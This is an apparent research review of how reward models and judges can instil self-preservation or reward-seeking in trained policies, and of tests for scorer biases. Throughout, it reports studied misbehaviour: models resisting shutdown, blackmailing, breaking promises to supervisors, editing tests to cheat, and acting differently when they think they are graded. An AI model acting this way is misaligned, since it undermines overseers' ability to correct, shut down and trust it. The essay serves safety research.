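An experiment without a scorer gives some idea of how far a trained habit can spread. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on single answers in which the model defended its continued operation, for instance by mentioning unfinished work. The experimenters then tested them in 36 longer scenarios about events such as shutdown, replacement and lockout. The habit spread to these new conversations, and one version of the training data produced clearly stronger self-preservation than the others. In an example that a judge scored 8 out of 10, however, the model only argued for its survival and did not refuse or deceive anyone.

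### Why a scorer doesn't need a plan

A reward model takes no actions, has no memory of earlier responses and can't track how the policy is changing, so it seems strange to suppose it could give another model a will to survive.

But training doesn't require the scorer to intend anything. A small bonus for replies that argue for keeping the chatbot running could make such replies more common, as happened with the word "galactic" in the short stories. Simulated robots learned to prolong their episodes even when the discriminator was untrained.

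A scorer without a plan can only reward what it detects in the response it is scoring, so it can't deliberately reward harmless first steps towards a distant aim, as a scorer with a plan could. If it scores chat replies, it can favour talk about survival, but any change in how the policy acts, beyond what it says, depends on how the policy generalizes.

A scorer that rates records of an agent's actions could reinforce the conduct directly. Suppose it gives 1 point for finishing a task and subtracts 0.4 for ignoring a request to stop. An agent that ignores the request and finishes scores 0.6, while one that stops scores 0. Training on these scores would teach the agent to ignore the request, even though the scorer penalizes doing so.

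A preference for power could arise in a similar way if people reward useful steps. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they see as a means to it. If labellers approve when an agent secures access to a database that it needs, the scorer may learn to favour access in general. The policy could then keep its access after finishing the task. The high rate of resistance to giving up access in SurvAIval fits this explanation, but also fits several others.

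### Whether reward becomes the goal

Another objection is that reward shapes a policy without becoming what the policy wants. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives the example of an AI whose reward button is pressed whenever it puts trash in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. If the AI wasn't thinking about reward, no such thoughts are strengthened. The AI may later learn what the button does without wanting to press it.

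According to the essay, selecting for high reward need not produce models that seek it, because training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward, like the green arrow at the exit in Hubinger's maze example. Its other example is evolution, which selected for passing on genes without producing people who care mainly about that.

This is a good objection to the idea that a policy must adopt its scorer's verdict as a goal. It is a much weaker objection to the hypothesis about a scorer's preference, because training can reinforce self-preserving behaviour even if the policy doesn't care about the score. In the trash example, Turner expects the reinforced computations to activate in many situations and steer the AI towards a future in which the trash is gone. By the same reasoning, a model that earns higher scores for keeping itself running in many settings might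 learn a general tendency to do so. It might equally learn a separate habit for each setting, since both would earn the same scores in training.

The essay also covers only policy-gradient methods such as PPO, and Turner said at the time that the effect of starting from a pretrained language model still needed analysis. Such a model may already know about rewards and graders. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. There is some evidence that training can move a policy toward seeking reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's o3 became more responsive to what it believed its grader rewarded as reinforcement learning went on. But a policy that seeks high scores may protect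 itself only when doing so helps it earn them.

### Simpler sources of self-preservation

A policy could resist shutdown without learning to do so from its scorer. Pretraining text contains many stories about machines that fight being turned off, and a model may act like one of those characters. Such text can influence this behaviour. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, which reduced blackmail in its test scenarios from 65 to 19 percent. In earlier versions of the test, models threatened an executive who planned to shut them down. The reduction doesn't establish that stories caused the original behaviour, though.

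The other simple source is the task. An agent can't finish its work once someone has switched it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. This argument, known as instrumental convergence, long predates today's language models. Chin describes tests by Palisade Research, a safety organization, in which models solved maths problems and were told that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it had one.

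That drop suggests that much of the resistance came from ambiguity about which instruction mattered more. Migliarini and colleagues cite Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who make a similar criticism of this work. But Palisade also found that models resisted more when told they would never run again, and ambiguity alone is a weaker explanation for that. Its researchers suggest that training on maths and coding problems may teach models to work around obstacles, because it mainly rewards correct final answers. A program can check such answers, so this explanation doesn't need a learned scorer with its own preference.

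One way to test whether an agent resists replacement for the sake of its task or from a more general tendency is to vary whether the replacement can finish the work equally well. If it can, an agent that cares only about the task has little reason to resist. Emphasizing the task in the prompt is less informative, because *Survive at All Costs* (2026) found that models made more risky choices under a threat to their survival when told to put their mission first, but also when told to value themselves or their long-term interests.

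SurvAIval's scenarios provide a partial test, because the experimenters could weaken one pressure at a time. Restricting the agent instead of deleting it cut the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome from 24 to 12 percent. It was the only change that reduced cases where agents cited their own fate, while four other changes reduced cases where they cited the task. Both kinds of reason therefore seem to matter, although an agent's stated reason may not be the cause of its behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues make no claim about intent.

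To isolate the scorer's contribution, researchers would need an experiment like the one with the good-for-humanity model, but with tests of behavior. They would train copies of one policy on the same tasks, using scorers that score self-preservation differently. If the tendency comes from pretraining, it should be present before this training and about equally strong in every copy afterwards. If the scorer contributes, the copies should diverge, each toward its own scorer's preferences, including in tests where the agent has no task to protect.

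Earlier fine-tuning could confound the comparison. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) has a useful design for avoiding this. It compares five sequences of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, and uses balanced data in every stage before the last. Most models then enter the last stage without a strong preference for either side, so a preference that appears afterward is easier to attribute to that stage.

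### Judges that reason about what they are doing

The objection that a scorer can't plan is weaker for a judge that reasons in words. Such a judge may know that it is grading another model and could work out that its grades will change that model. To steer training deliberately, it would also need a reason and a way to recognize which responses to favour. It wouldn't need to remember earlier responses, because copies of the judge with the same prompt could reach the same conclusion each time.

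*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges respond to the consequences of their verdicts. Three judges classified the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under different prompts. One prompt mentioned no consequences. The others each gave one consequence: retraining for low scores, permanent shutdown for low scores, or deployment to millions of users for high scores. The table shows results for borderline harmful responses on one safety benchmark. The first column of figures gives the percentage that each judge called unsafe with no consequences mentioned, and the other columns give the change from that figure in percentage points.

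| Judge | No consequences | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1 | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7 | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |

Every judge became more lenient, whatever the stated consequence. If the judges had been protecting the models they graded, shutdown should have had the largest effect, but it didn't for any of them. The prospect of deployment should also have given a careful judge reason to be stricter. Gupta and colleagues think the judges have a trained tendency to avoid conflict. Overall, 58 of the 72 comparisons showed leniency or no change, but grouping the two makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is.

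The leniency would still affect a policy trained on these verdicts. Qwen labeled 10 percent of the clearly safe responses unsafe when the prompt mentioned no consequences, and 7.3 percent when it mentioned retraining. The gap between the rates of unsafe verdicts for borderline and safe responses narrowed from 28.7 to 25.4 points. This slightly weakens the policy's incentive to avoid borderline answers, but doesn't push it towards survival in particular.

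A judge could conceivably steer a policy in favour of other models on purpose, since *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports that models may act to preserve other models. A judge could also affect traits not mentioned in its grades. Judges told to be rude or harsh, for example, slightly changed how their students described themselves. But neither result shows a judge using its grades to give a policy a wish for survival or power.

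Reading a judge's reasoning might not reveal such an attempt. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and a keyword search of 4,560 such passages found no mention of the consequences, even though the consequences had affected its verdicts. Comparing its verdicts on the same responses under different prompts did reveal the effect.

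## Holding the scorer's preference or seeking its approval

A policy that has adopted its scorer's preference acts on that preference no matter what is scoring it. The same training can instead produce an approval-seeking policy, which many researchers call reward-seeking. It models its scorer and outputs whatever the scorer seems to favor. The two kinds of policy can look identical during training and behave very differently afterwards.

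### A scorer that likes chocolate

Suppose a reward model scores a recipe 0.3 points higher if it contains chocolate. Two policies add chocolate to every recipe, one because it has come to favour chocolate and the other because it has learned that its scorer gives recipes with chocolate higher scores. Both earn the same scores, so training on those scores can't favour one over the other. The policies behave differently only when their beliefs about the scorer change ("belief" means information that affects what a policy does).

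| Situation | Policy that favours chocolate | Policy that seeks approval |
|---|---|---|
| Training with the original scorer | Adds chocolate | Adds chocolate |
| It believes a new scorer dislikes chocolate | Adds chocolate | Leaves it out |
| It has read that its scorer also likes cinnamon | Adds only chocolate | Adds both |
| It believes nobody is scoring | Adds chocolate | Depends on what else it has learned |

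As with the green arrow in the maze, a model's behaviour in training isn't enough to identify its motive. Mallen and Shlegeris point out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) that a wish for reward, a collection of context-dependent habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal could all produce behaviour that reinforcement learning selects for.

A policy that seeks approval might want it for its own sake or to avoid being modified. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* also distinguishes wanting a high reward for the whole task from wanting each action to be reinforced.

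### A model built to exploit its scorer

The chocolate example comes from a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built in 2025 for an exercise in which auditing teams tried to discover its hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues describe how it was made and replicate it using Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

Training for both versions began with the same synthetic documents, which describe 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. According to the documents, reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate, and give health advice lower scores for telling the user to see a doctor. At this stage the model learns what supposedly raises or lowers scores, but it is not rewarded for acting on that knowledge.

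The next stage rewarded the model for exploiting 46 of the biases and held out five (a later stage used the remaining one). To train on the 46, Anthropic used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while Sheshadri and colleagues used DPO. Their model wrote four responses to each ordinary prompt under instructions to maximize a reward model's score and two without those instructions. A language model counted how many of the listed biases each response exploited, and the experimenters paired the two responses with the highest counts against the two with the lowest. They filtered out examples where a held-out bias was relevant.

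They then tested five of the 46 trained biases and all five held-out ones, with 100 prompts for each. A prompt testing the chocolate bias, for example, could ask for a hummus recipe. DPO made the model exploit both the trained and the held-out biases more often. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring responses also made the model exploit the trained biases more often, but it exploited the held-out ones less often than it had after training on the documents alone.

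The researchers suspect that their filter caused this difference. If it missed some examples where the response could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't, supervised fine-tuning on them would have trained the model not to exploit that bias. In a DPO pair of this kind, neither response would have exploited the bias, so the contrast between them would not have trained the model for or against it.

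Learning 46 separate habits would not explain why the policy also shows the five held-out biases. The documents attribute both the trained and the held-out biases to reward models, and this is the link between them. This is good evidence that the policy learned something general, but it may have learned to act out every bias the documents attribute to reward models without caring about a scorer.

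Another test helps separate these explanations. The model reads several news articles, one of which reveals a preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and then answers a question about a different article. The preference belongs either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. A model that merely acts out preferences it has read about should do so equally often in both cases. In Anthropic's model, which was based on Claude Haiku, the difference in favour of reward models' preferences grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama replication, it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The evidence for approval-seeking is therefore stronger in Anthropic's model than in the Llama replication.

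Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the Llama version with a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature was active both when the model exploited several unrelated biases and when it read the documents about them. This suggests a shared mechanism, though in the original Llama the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical content.

Neither model is evidence of how often ordinary training produces approval-seeking, because the experimenters built it in deliberately. But a policy can evidently act on a preference it has read about, even if it never received a score for doing so.

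### Why the measurement needs two sides

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, set out to measure approval-seeking in models that nobody had built to seek approval. They use "grader" for anything that scores a model's output, whether a program or a learned scorer.

The obvious test for approval-seeking is to mention a grader in the prompt. In one case, a user asked a version of o3 for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. But capable models often recognize such prompts as tests. Some sided with the user because they thought the real grader wanted them to, so a model that seeks approval can still pass.

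The researchers therefore fine-tuned the models on synthetic documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, to change their beliefs. The documents describe what the grader likes but never how AI models behave, because a model could imitate any behaviour they described. Most of the preferences concern harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to build a Python list with a compact list comprehension or a longer for-loop.

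If a model reads that the grader rewards comprehensions and then writes more of them, it may be seeking approval, or it may have inferred that users want comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues call the second explanation belief transfer. A shorter account of their work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), adds that training on so many documents about comprehensions may simply bring them to mind more readily.

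Belief transfer confounded the researchers' early experiments. They had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the company's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that OpenAI's leadership would want to comply with the regulation, so it wrote comprehensions. Its behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents were about, so the researchers couldn't tell from the change whom the model was trying to please.

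Their solution was to train two copies of each model. One reads that the grader likes comprehensions and users like for-loops, and the other reads the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them − rate of comprehensions when users like them

Both copies read equally about comprehensions and for-loops, so any effect of mentioning comprehensions should largely cancel out. Belief transfer is also much less likely, because the documents explicitly state that users want the opposite of what the grader prefers.

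A policy that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows users has a gap of −100. A policy that has adopted a preference for comprehensions writes them in both cases, so its gap is zero. The measure can therefore detect approval-seeking but not an adopted preference, since a model that ignored the documents would also have a gap of zero.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it had been trained to please. But on three other tests, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader when the two conflicted. The original model already favored the grader, and the training may have been too weak to overcome that.

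### What the tested models did

The main results come from four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap between the two changed comparatively little, which counts against the idea that later versions are just better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests but smaller and less certain on the other two.

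Højmark and colleagues also tested whether beliefs about the grader affect honesty. In one scenario, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often the model made the promise and then broke it.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
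|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any documents, the late version had already broken the promise at close to the 87 percent rate, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. This is consistent with the model having already assumed that the grader rewards finishing. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise most of the time, even though the documents described leaders who wanted the opposite. Results were similar in a second scenario, about falsifying regulatory reports.

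Each of these figures comes from a single fine-tuning run. When the researchers repeated one coding-style setting five times on a smaller model, the results varied by 4 to 6 points. The repeats shared most of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger, but a 78-point gap is unlikely to be noise.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained on coding tasks with automatic tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the cheating models had a larger average grader gap for comprehensions than the original models. The gap was 86 points for the gpt-oss-120b cheater and 33 for its original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it was 15 points for the cheater and 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so the models seem to have learned something broader than those methods.

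A program supplied the reward for the cheating models, so approval-seeking doesn't require a learned scorer. But a policy that learns approval-seeking from automatic tests might later act on whatever it believes about a reward model or a judge.

It isn't clear how general the effect is. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. Olmo's training may not produce approval-seeking, or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret. Their evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from only one run.

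### What happens when the scorer changes

An approval-seeking policy can act on a scorer's accidental preference only if it has some idea that the preference exists, so approval-seeking poorly explains the stranger cases. Nobody had told the story-writing policy that its reward model favoured "galactic", or told the judges' students which animal their judge preferred. Direct reinforcement explains these cases more simply, although a policy could also learn something about its scorer's preferences from experience.

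Conversely, an approval-seeking policy can act on a preference that its scorer doesn't have, if it believes the scorer does. Marks and colleagues' documents imitate pretraining text. Real papers about the biases of reward models may end up in pretraining text too, and a policy could learn about a bias from them.

An adopted preference doesn't depend on such beliefs, so it should remain when the scorer is gone. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, give some idea of how long one can last. They used documents, example answers and a judge's scores to teach gpt-oss-20b to prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones, and American companies to foreign ones. The original model rarely made these choices, but the trained models almost always did. Further training that rewarded other behaviour, either answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems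 or exploiting loopholes in coding tasks, often eroded the preference for America. Some effects of the earlier training survived, since models trained on the loopholes still cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike the coding ones.

These results don't establish that the judge's scores alone would have produced a lasting preference. The experimenters also didn't vary what the models believed about their scorers, so approval-seeking could explain some of the choices. A policy may keep choosing what a scorer prefers long after training because it believes it is still being scored.

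A small experiment with newer models suggests how much such a belief can matter. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts at a task with a tempting shortcut, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work very tentative. The experiment also had no rival party, so the added statement may have led Fable 5.2 to infer that the user wanted honest work, or merely reminded it of good behaviour.

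The distinction also affects how developers can fix an unwanted trait. If a policy has adopted a preference for chocolate, further training with a corrected scorer should gradually weaken that preference. The same training might teach an approval-seeking policy only that this scorer gives chocolate low scores, and leave it still seeking the next scorer's approval. An approval-seeking policy would also tend to do well on safety tests, because it would behave in the way it expects the grader to approve.

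### Which is more common

No one has measured how often training produces each kind of policy. On tests designed to bring out approval-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where the model wrote nothing about grading. However, a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

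The known verbal habits look more like adopted preferences than attempts to win approval. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, as one would expect if the model had adopted the preference. But a model seeking approval could have done the same if it misjudged where the reward applied. Nobody seems to have tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its scorer affects how often it mentions goblins or says "Okay" or "galactic".

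Whether a model comes to hold the scorer's preference or seek its approval may depend on the kind of training. A preference for chocolate earns higher scores only from scorers that like chocolate, whereas approval-seeking earns them from any scorer whose preferences the model can work out. Training on many tasks with visible criteria, as in coding, should therefore favour approval-seeking, provided the model already sometimes thinks about graders, a condition Turner also sets. When the scorer's preference is hard to work out, the model is more likely to learn the preferred behaviour as a direct habit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method that could test this reasoning by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

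A policy can also have both traits. Højmark and colleagues treat approval-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with the setting, so a model might follow simple habits in ordinary chat and reason about graders when it writes code. A single behaviour can also have both causes. Suppose a policy adds chocolate to 70 percent of recipes when it believes its scorer likes chocolate and 40 percent when it believes its scorer dislikes it. The belief accounts for the 30-point difference. If the model added chocolate to only 5 percent of recipes before training, most of the 40 percent rate is probably a habit learned in training.

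## Testing a scorer before it trains anything

A scorer is easier to examine than the policy it trains. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, and developers can query it thousands of times before it trains anything. A policy that seeks approval may behave well whenever it expects a grader to see its answers, so those answers are poor evidence of the scorer's preferences.

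### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest test uses matched pairs, which differ in only one feature. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the strength of a reward model's preference as

strength = average of [ r(with the feature) − r(without it) ]

over many prompts and pairs. Subtracting within each pair removes the differences between prompts, which are often much larger than the preference itself.

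Suppose eight pairs give differences of 0.9, −0.2, 0.4, 1.1, 0.3, −0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. The mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.55. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of pairs gives a standard error of 0.19. With so few pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.86, so the reward model might have no preference. A hundred pairs with the same mean and spread would narrow the interval to roughly 0.29 to 0.51.

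When the KL penalty is weak, a bonus of just 0.1 for a rare word can make the trained model use it often. With this much spread, it takes about 120 pairs to bring the standard error down to 0.05, so a test with 20 pairs would usually miss a bonus that small.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) gives an example at a realistic scale. A language model wrote two similar responses to each of 1,000 prompts, one with the keyword "AI" and one without. One reward model gave the keyword versions an average score of 5.84 and the others 5.23, and it scored the keyword version higher in 76.9 percent of pairs. Four other reward models scored the keyword versions lower on average. These four models are a useful control, because if the keyword versions had simply been better written, they should have scored them higher too.

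An edit meant to change one feature usually changes others too. Adding a list, for example, may also make a response longer or clearer. Wang and colleagues told their rewriting model to keep length, tone and even factual mistakes unchanged, and they repeated the edits with models from three companies, since different rewriters are less likely to make the same accidental changes. When they asked another model to guess the intended feature from the pairs, it was nearly always right. These checks can't guarantee that nothing else changed.

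A test can also miss a preference that appears only on certain kinds of prompts. On 512 varied prompts, the reward model that Wang and colleagues studied favoured only bold text among seven kinds of formatting. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists.

### Regression on features that are already there

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, measured preferences without editing any responses. They took about 160,800 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 Turbo mark whether each response had each of 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were things a reward model might learn to favour by accident. They then fitted

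score = constant for the prompt + sum of the weights of the features present + error

and called each weight the feature's imprint. Both responses in a pair share the prompt's constant, so only the differences between them affect the weights.

They did this for two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one trained without the Anthropic dataset and one trained with it. The weight for harmlessness was −0.85 in the first and 2.09 in the second, while the weight for eloquence was 1.40 in the first and 0.81 in the second. The second model should therefore score a response that is both harmless and eloquent 2.90 points higher than one that is neither, other things equal. Training on the dataset taught the model to reward harmlessness, as intended, and weakened the accidental preference for eloquence without removing it.

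The second model still disagreed with the human choice in 26 percent of pairs. Some of these disagreements probably come from bad labels. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human choice in 86 percent of the pairs where both reward models agreed with it, but in only 34 percent of the pairs where both disagreed. But GPT-4 Turbo could be making the same mistakes as the reward models.

A regression can attribute an effect to the wrong feature. If eloquent responses also tend to be more accurate, and accuracy isn't one of the features in the regression, some of accuracy's effect on the score will be attributed to eloquence. But the method works on natural responses, so a developer could apply it to the starting policy's own output, which determines the traits that training reinforces.

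### Looking inside the scorer

Both of these tests use only the text that goes into the scorer and the numbers that come out. A sparse autoencoder is a small network for examining the scorer's internal state. It learns to rewrite that state as a sum of a few features from a large catalogue, in the hope that a person can recognize what each feature stands for.

The forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes how this works on a reward model. The researchers trained autoencoders on six layers of the model, with about 32,000 features per layer. From a dataset of about 160,000 pairs, they selected the 2,000 with the largest score gaps. They estimated how much each feature affected the score using a low-compute approximation called attribution patching, and narrowed the features to 300. They then removed these one at a time and recorded how the score actually changed.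 This took about a hundredth of the computation needed to remove every feature.

One feature responded to "I don't know", and removing it raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. Another group of features responded to the assistant admitting that it was wrong and the user was right. This admission raised the score even when the original answer was correct, and removing three of the features reversed only part of the increase. Removing the five most important features for web addresses also failed to close the gap in score that web addresses caused. Edits based on some features that seemed to represent films and famous people didn't change the score as expected. The catalogue of features is evidently incomplete, and a feature's apparent meaning can be wrong.

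A commenter asked whether this is any better than what AI companies already do, which is to read high-scoring responses, guess what they have in common and test the guess with an edit. The author replied that the features can reveal side effects of an edit. For example, someone who shortens a response to test for length may also delete its final full stop, and a feature for punctuation would show that. This is a sensible use, but the author had little confidence that the method could find unknown preferences across a large dataset. Wang and colleagues also report little success in their first attempts with sparse autoencoders.

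Later work is more encouraging. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared several concept-discovery methods on more than 27,000 pairs of responses judged by three language models. Methods based on sparse autoencoders found much more readable features than the alternatives and predicted the verdicts about as well. This approach uses embeddings (numerical summaries of text), so it should also work for judges whose internals are secret. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a similar encoder to find which attributes a reward model is sensitive to, then adjusts only the final layer, which produces the score. Averaged across five reward models, one version improved results on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points.

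### Automated search

In 2025, exhaustive token search could already find a reward model's preferences without a list of candidates to test, but only in very short answers. Wang and colleagues built a search that works on full-length responses and uses only the reward model's scores.

The experimenters chose 20 topics, such as Python debugging and questions about made-up events, and generated prompts for each. Six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. A language model then compared the answers to each prompt and proposed features that distinguished the high-scoring ones. The experimenters reversed the scores it was shown, so the high-scoring answers were presented to it as the bad ones. This made it more likely to propose features that people would dislike.

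The search then ran in rounds, each testing the current features with matched pairs. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose the version it preferred in each pair. The search kept features that the reward model favoured and the judge disliked, and a language model wrote four variations of each for the next round. This produced about 320 candidates per topic in all. A strict statistical test on new prompts and a check by hand narrowed the survivors to 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 passed for both the reward model and the judge.

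The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. The strangest candidate was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it by luck, after one sampled answer contained a typo. The first candidate was spelling mistakes, which lowered the score. Variations led to repeated words, then to extra spacing, which raised the score by 0.91 in that round's test, and finally to triple spaces.

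A more worrying result came from questions about made-up events, where the search found that the reward model gave higher scores to responses with a short quotation attributed to an official. From this, Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference for invented details and tested for it. Invented details raised the score by an average of 2.52 points, but the judge preferred the version containing them only 16 percent of the time.

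To see what the search might miss, they planted known preferences in a reward model and checked whether the first step proposed them. It often did, even when random noise nearly drowned out the preference, but it worked best when the sampled answers included a fair share both with and without the preferred feature. If none of the sampled answers contain a feature, the search can find it only through a lucky chain of variations, as it did with the triple spaces.

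The search also can't find a preference that the judge shares. If the judge favors flattery, as the commercial models tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues did, the search would discard a reward model's preference for flattery as harmless.

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, search for biases in judges instead. They add a known bias to the worse of two answers, ask the judge to explain the verdicts it then gets wrong, and have another model look for new biases in those explanations. They find 14 to 48 biases per judge across seven open models, with fewer in the larger Qwen models they compare. But they count a bias as valid if adding it to the worse answers raises the judge's error rate by any amount, so some of the 48 are probably noise.

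*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to explain why one response scored higher than another. An explanation succeeds if adding the feature it names to the lower-scored response raises that response's score, and removing the feature from the higher-scored response lowers its score. The trained explainers passed both tests 38 to 48 percent of the time, compared with 35 to 38 percent for GPT-4o without this training. From 50 pairs of responses, the researchers identified six plausible biases in one reward model, including preferences for restating the user's question and for adding precise ranges of uncertainty.

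### Why benchmarks miss small preferences

Standard benchmarks count a scorer's right and wrong verdicts but don't measure the gap between its scores, so they can easily miss a small preference that matters in training.

Suppose a reward model gives a bonus of 0.1 for "Okay", and one pair in 20 contains the word in only one response. The bonus can change which response scores higher only if the two scores are otherwise within 0.1 of each other. If that is true of 4 percent of those pairs, and the response with "Okay" would otherwise score lower in half of them, the bonus changes the result for one pair in 1,000 overall. Some of these changes may even be corrections. Yet in training at β = 0.02, the same bonus raises the word's frequency from 1 to 60 percent.

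A benchmark can also miss a large preference if it contains few examples of it. Puri and Prakash's reward models came to prefer harmful advice but lost only about five points on RewardBench 2. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five high-quality reward models, including a state-of-the-art one, and still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found preferences for the style of particular language models and for the order in which answers appear.

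### What a fixed test set can't show about a repair

Once a test reveals a preference, developers will want to remove it and check that the repair worked. Lamparth and colleagues proved that running the repaired reward model on the same test set can't distinguish a successful repair from one that replaces the old bias with a new one.

The reason is that a test set contains fixed responses, while a policy produces its own. Consider a reward model that favours long answers and a repair that penalizes length. In this simplified example there are only three kinds of answer:

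| Answer | True quality | Score before repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and padded | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Short and careful | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Short and overconfident | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One starting policy gives padded answers half the time and careful ones the other half. Training at β = 1 with the original reward model raises the share of padded answers to 73 percent. With the repaired model, the share falls to 27 percent, and average quality is 1.73, compared with 1.27 with the original.

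A second starting policy gives padded answers half the time and overconfident ones the other half. The share of padded answers changes exactly as it did with the first policy, but overconfident answers take their place, so the repair has replaced one bias with another. Average quality is 0.27 with the repaired model, compared with 0.73 with the original.

The two cases differ in the mix of answers each policy tends to give, which the test set doesn't contain. The test set and the scores before and after the repair are the same in both cases, so any statistic calculated from them, such as accuracy or a win rate, is the same too. Knowing the true quality of every response in the test set doesn't help tell the cases apart, because that is also the same in both.

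The proof constructs four starting policies. With the same reward model, repair and test set, they lead to a clean success, a success with side effects, a swap of one bias for another, and an overcorrection that lowers quality without changing another bias. The proof assumes that training reaches the ideal policy for a fixed β and that the test set stays the same when the starting policy changes, as public benchmarks do. The theorem shows that such failures are possible, but it doesn't show how common they are.

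According to a second theorem, a developer can tell the four outcomes apart by comparing responses from the policies trained with the original and the repaired reward model, measuring the change in true quality and in every other unwanted feature. This is true almost by definition, since those two measurements define the outcomes. The comparison also requires a reliable measure of true quality and a complete list of unwanted features, and nobody fully has either. With an incomplete list, a developer can conclude at most that the repair caused no substitution among the listed features.

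Lamparth and colleagues' experiment shows that substitution happens in practice. Their length penalty also made the model more confident and less accurate. Accuracy fell from 56 to 41 percent on open-ended trivia questions but didn't change on a multiple-choice test, so a developer who checked only length and the multiple-choice test would have called the repair a success.

They also rechecked a published correction for length on five reward models. Across a whole set of responses, it reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now tended to give shorter answers higher scores, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the one with length before the correction.

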